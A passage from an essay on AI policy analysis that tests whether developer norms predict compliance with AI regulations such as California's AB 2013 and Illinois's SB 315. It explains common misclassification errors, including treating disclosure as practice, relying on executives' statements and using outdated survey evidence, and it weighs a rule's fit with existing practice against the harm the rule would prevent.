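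Only two of the six clearly match, and even this result benefits from hindsight. The theories behind the classes were chosen with these episodes in mind, and anyone who classifies a past rule now already knows how companies reacted to it. For example, someone could easily decide that developers had disapproved of AB 2013 because xAI later sued over it.

A classification based only on cost would have predicted the same two matches. It would also have better predicted how employers responded to Local Law 144, whose small fines and rare checks gave them little reason either to comply or to sue. The four classes also take no account of companies' dependence on European customers, which may lead them to sign the EU code even if they dislike it. An analyst could use Parker and Nielsen's questions on enforcement and outside influence to look for such incentives before making a prediction.

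Illinois offers a fairer test because its law, SB 315, provides for audits that most developers do not yet commission. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it. If developers approve of audits but do not practise them, most can be expected to meet a common deadline, but the quality of their audits will probably depend on how closely the state inspects them. Widespread refusal or litigation would be evidence against this classification. Researchers would need to publish their predictions before the companies respond.

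### How misclassification happens

The most common mistake is probably treating disclosure as practice. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study received credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the same government consortium. But only two had documented sharing information with the government. An analyst would therefore estimate practice at 100% by counting members, but at 12.5% by counting companies with documented sharing.

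A detailed policy can mislead in the same way. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) separated what OpenAI's framework requires from what it only requests or allows, and concluded that it guaranteed no mitigation practices. OpenAI may still carry out many of them, but the framework is much weaker evidence that OpenAI uses particular safeguards than that it publishes a safety policy.

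A practice can also look rarer than it is when developers do not disclose it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of 30 AI agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no data from third-party testing. The developers may have tested some of these agents without saying so. The study also counted products instead of companies, and many of the products would fall outside a law on frontier developers. Its figures therefore do not directly show how common a practice is among the five companies in the table.

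Executives' statements are poor evidence of staff norms. The chief executive of Z.ai signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although his company has not published a safety framework. Mistral's chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Neither statement shows what the companies' engineers think, and both men may have been addressing governments or customers. A survey of staff should ask about a specific requirement and remind respondents of the cost of complying.

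Old evidence causes a different error, because positions change. Altman's position on licensing changed within two years. In 2025, Anthropic opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, then later that year said that frontier safety was best handled at the federal level rather than by a patchwork of state laws. The 2023 survey also predates SB 53, the attack on Hugging Face and the weakening of the promises to pause. Where no newer survey exists, an analyst can calculate how many respondents would have to change their minds to change the requirement's class, as in the audit example.

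### Norm fit and the value of a rule

Norm fit helps predict whether companies will comply with a rule, but it does not show that the rule is worth having. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report their models' scores on capability tests. A law requiring this would fit existing practice very well but would probably not make anyone safer.

A company can also obey a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Guha and colleagues cite American guidance that employers should hire people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the majority. An employer that programs an algorithm to meet this figure exactly may create something close to a quota, which discrimination law disfavours.

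Conversely, a requirement that developers resist may prevent enough harm to justify the cost of enforcing it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that nuclear quality requirements account for 23% of what nuclear plants spend on concrete and 41% of what they spend on steel. Whether those requirements are excessive also depends on the accidents they prevent. To compare two AI rules, an analyst would need to estimate how much harm each would prevent if every company complied, then multiply that by the share likely to comply. A rule that could prevent 100 units of harm would prevent 40 with 40% compliance, which is more than the 9.5 prevented by a 10-unit rule with 95% compliance, before counting the costs of either.
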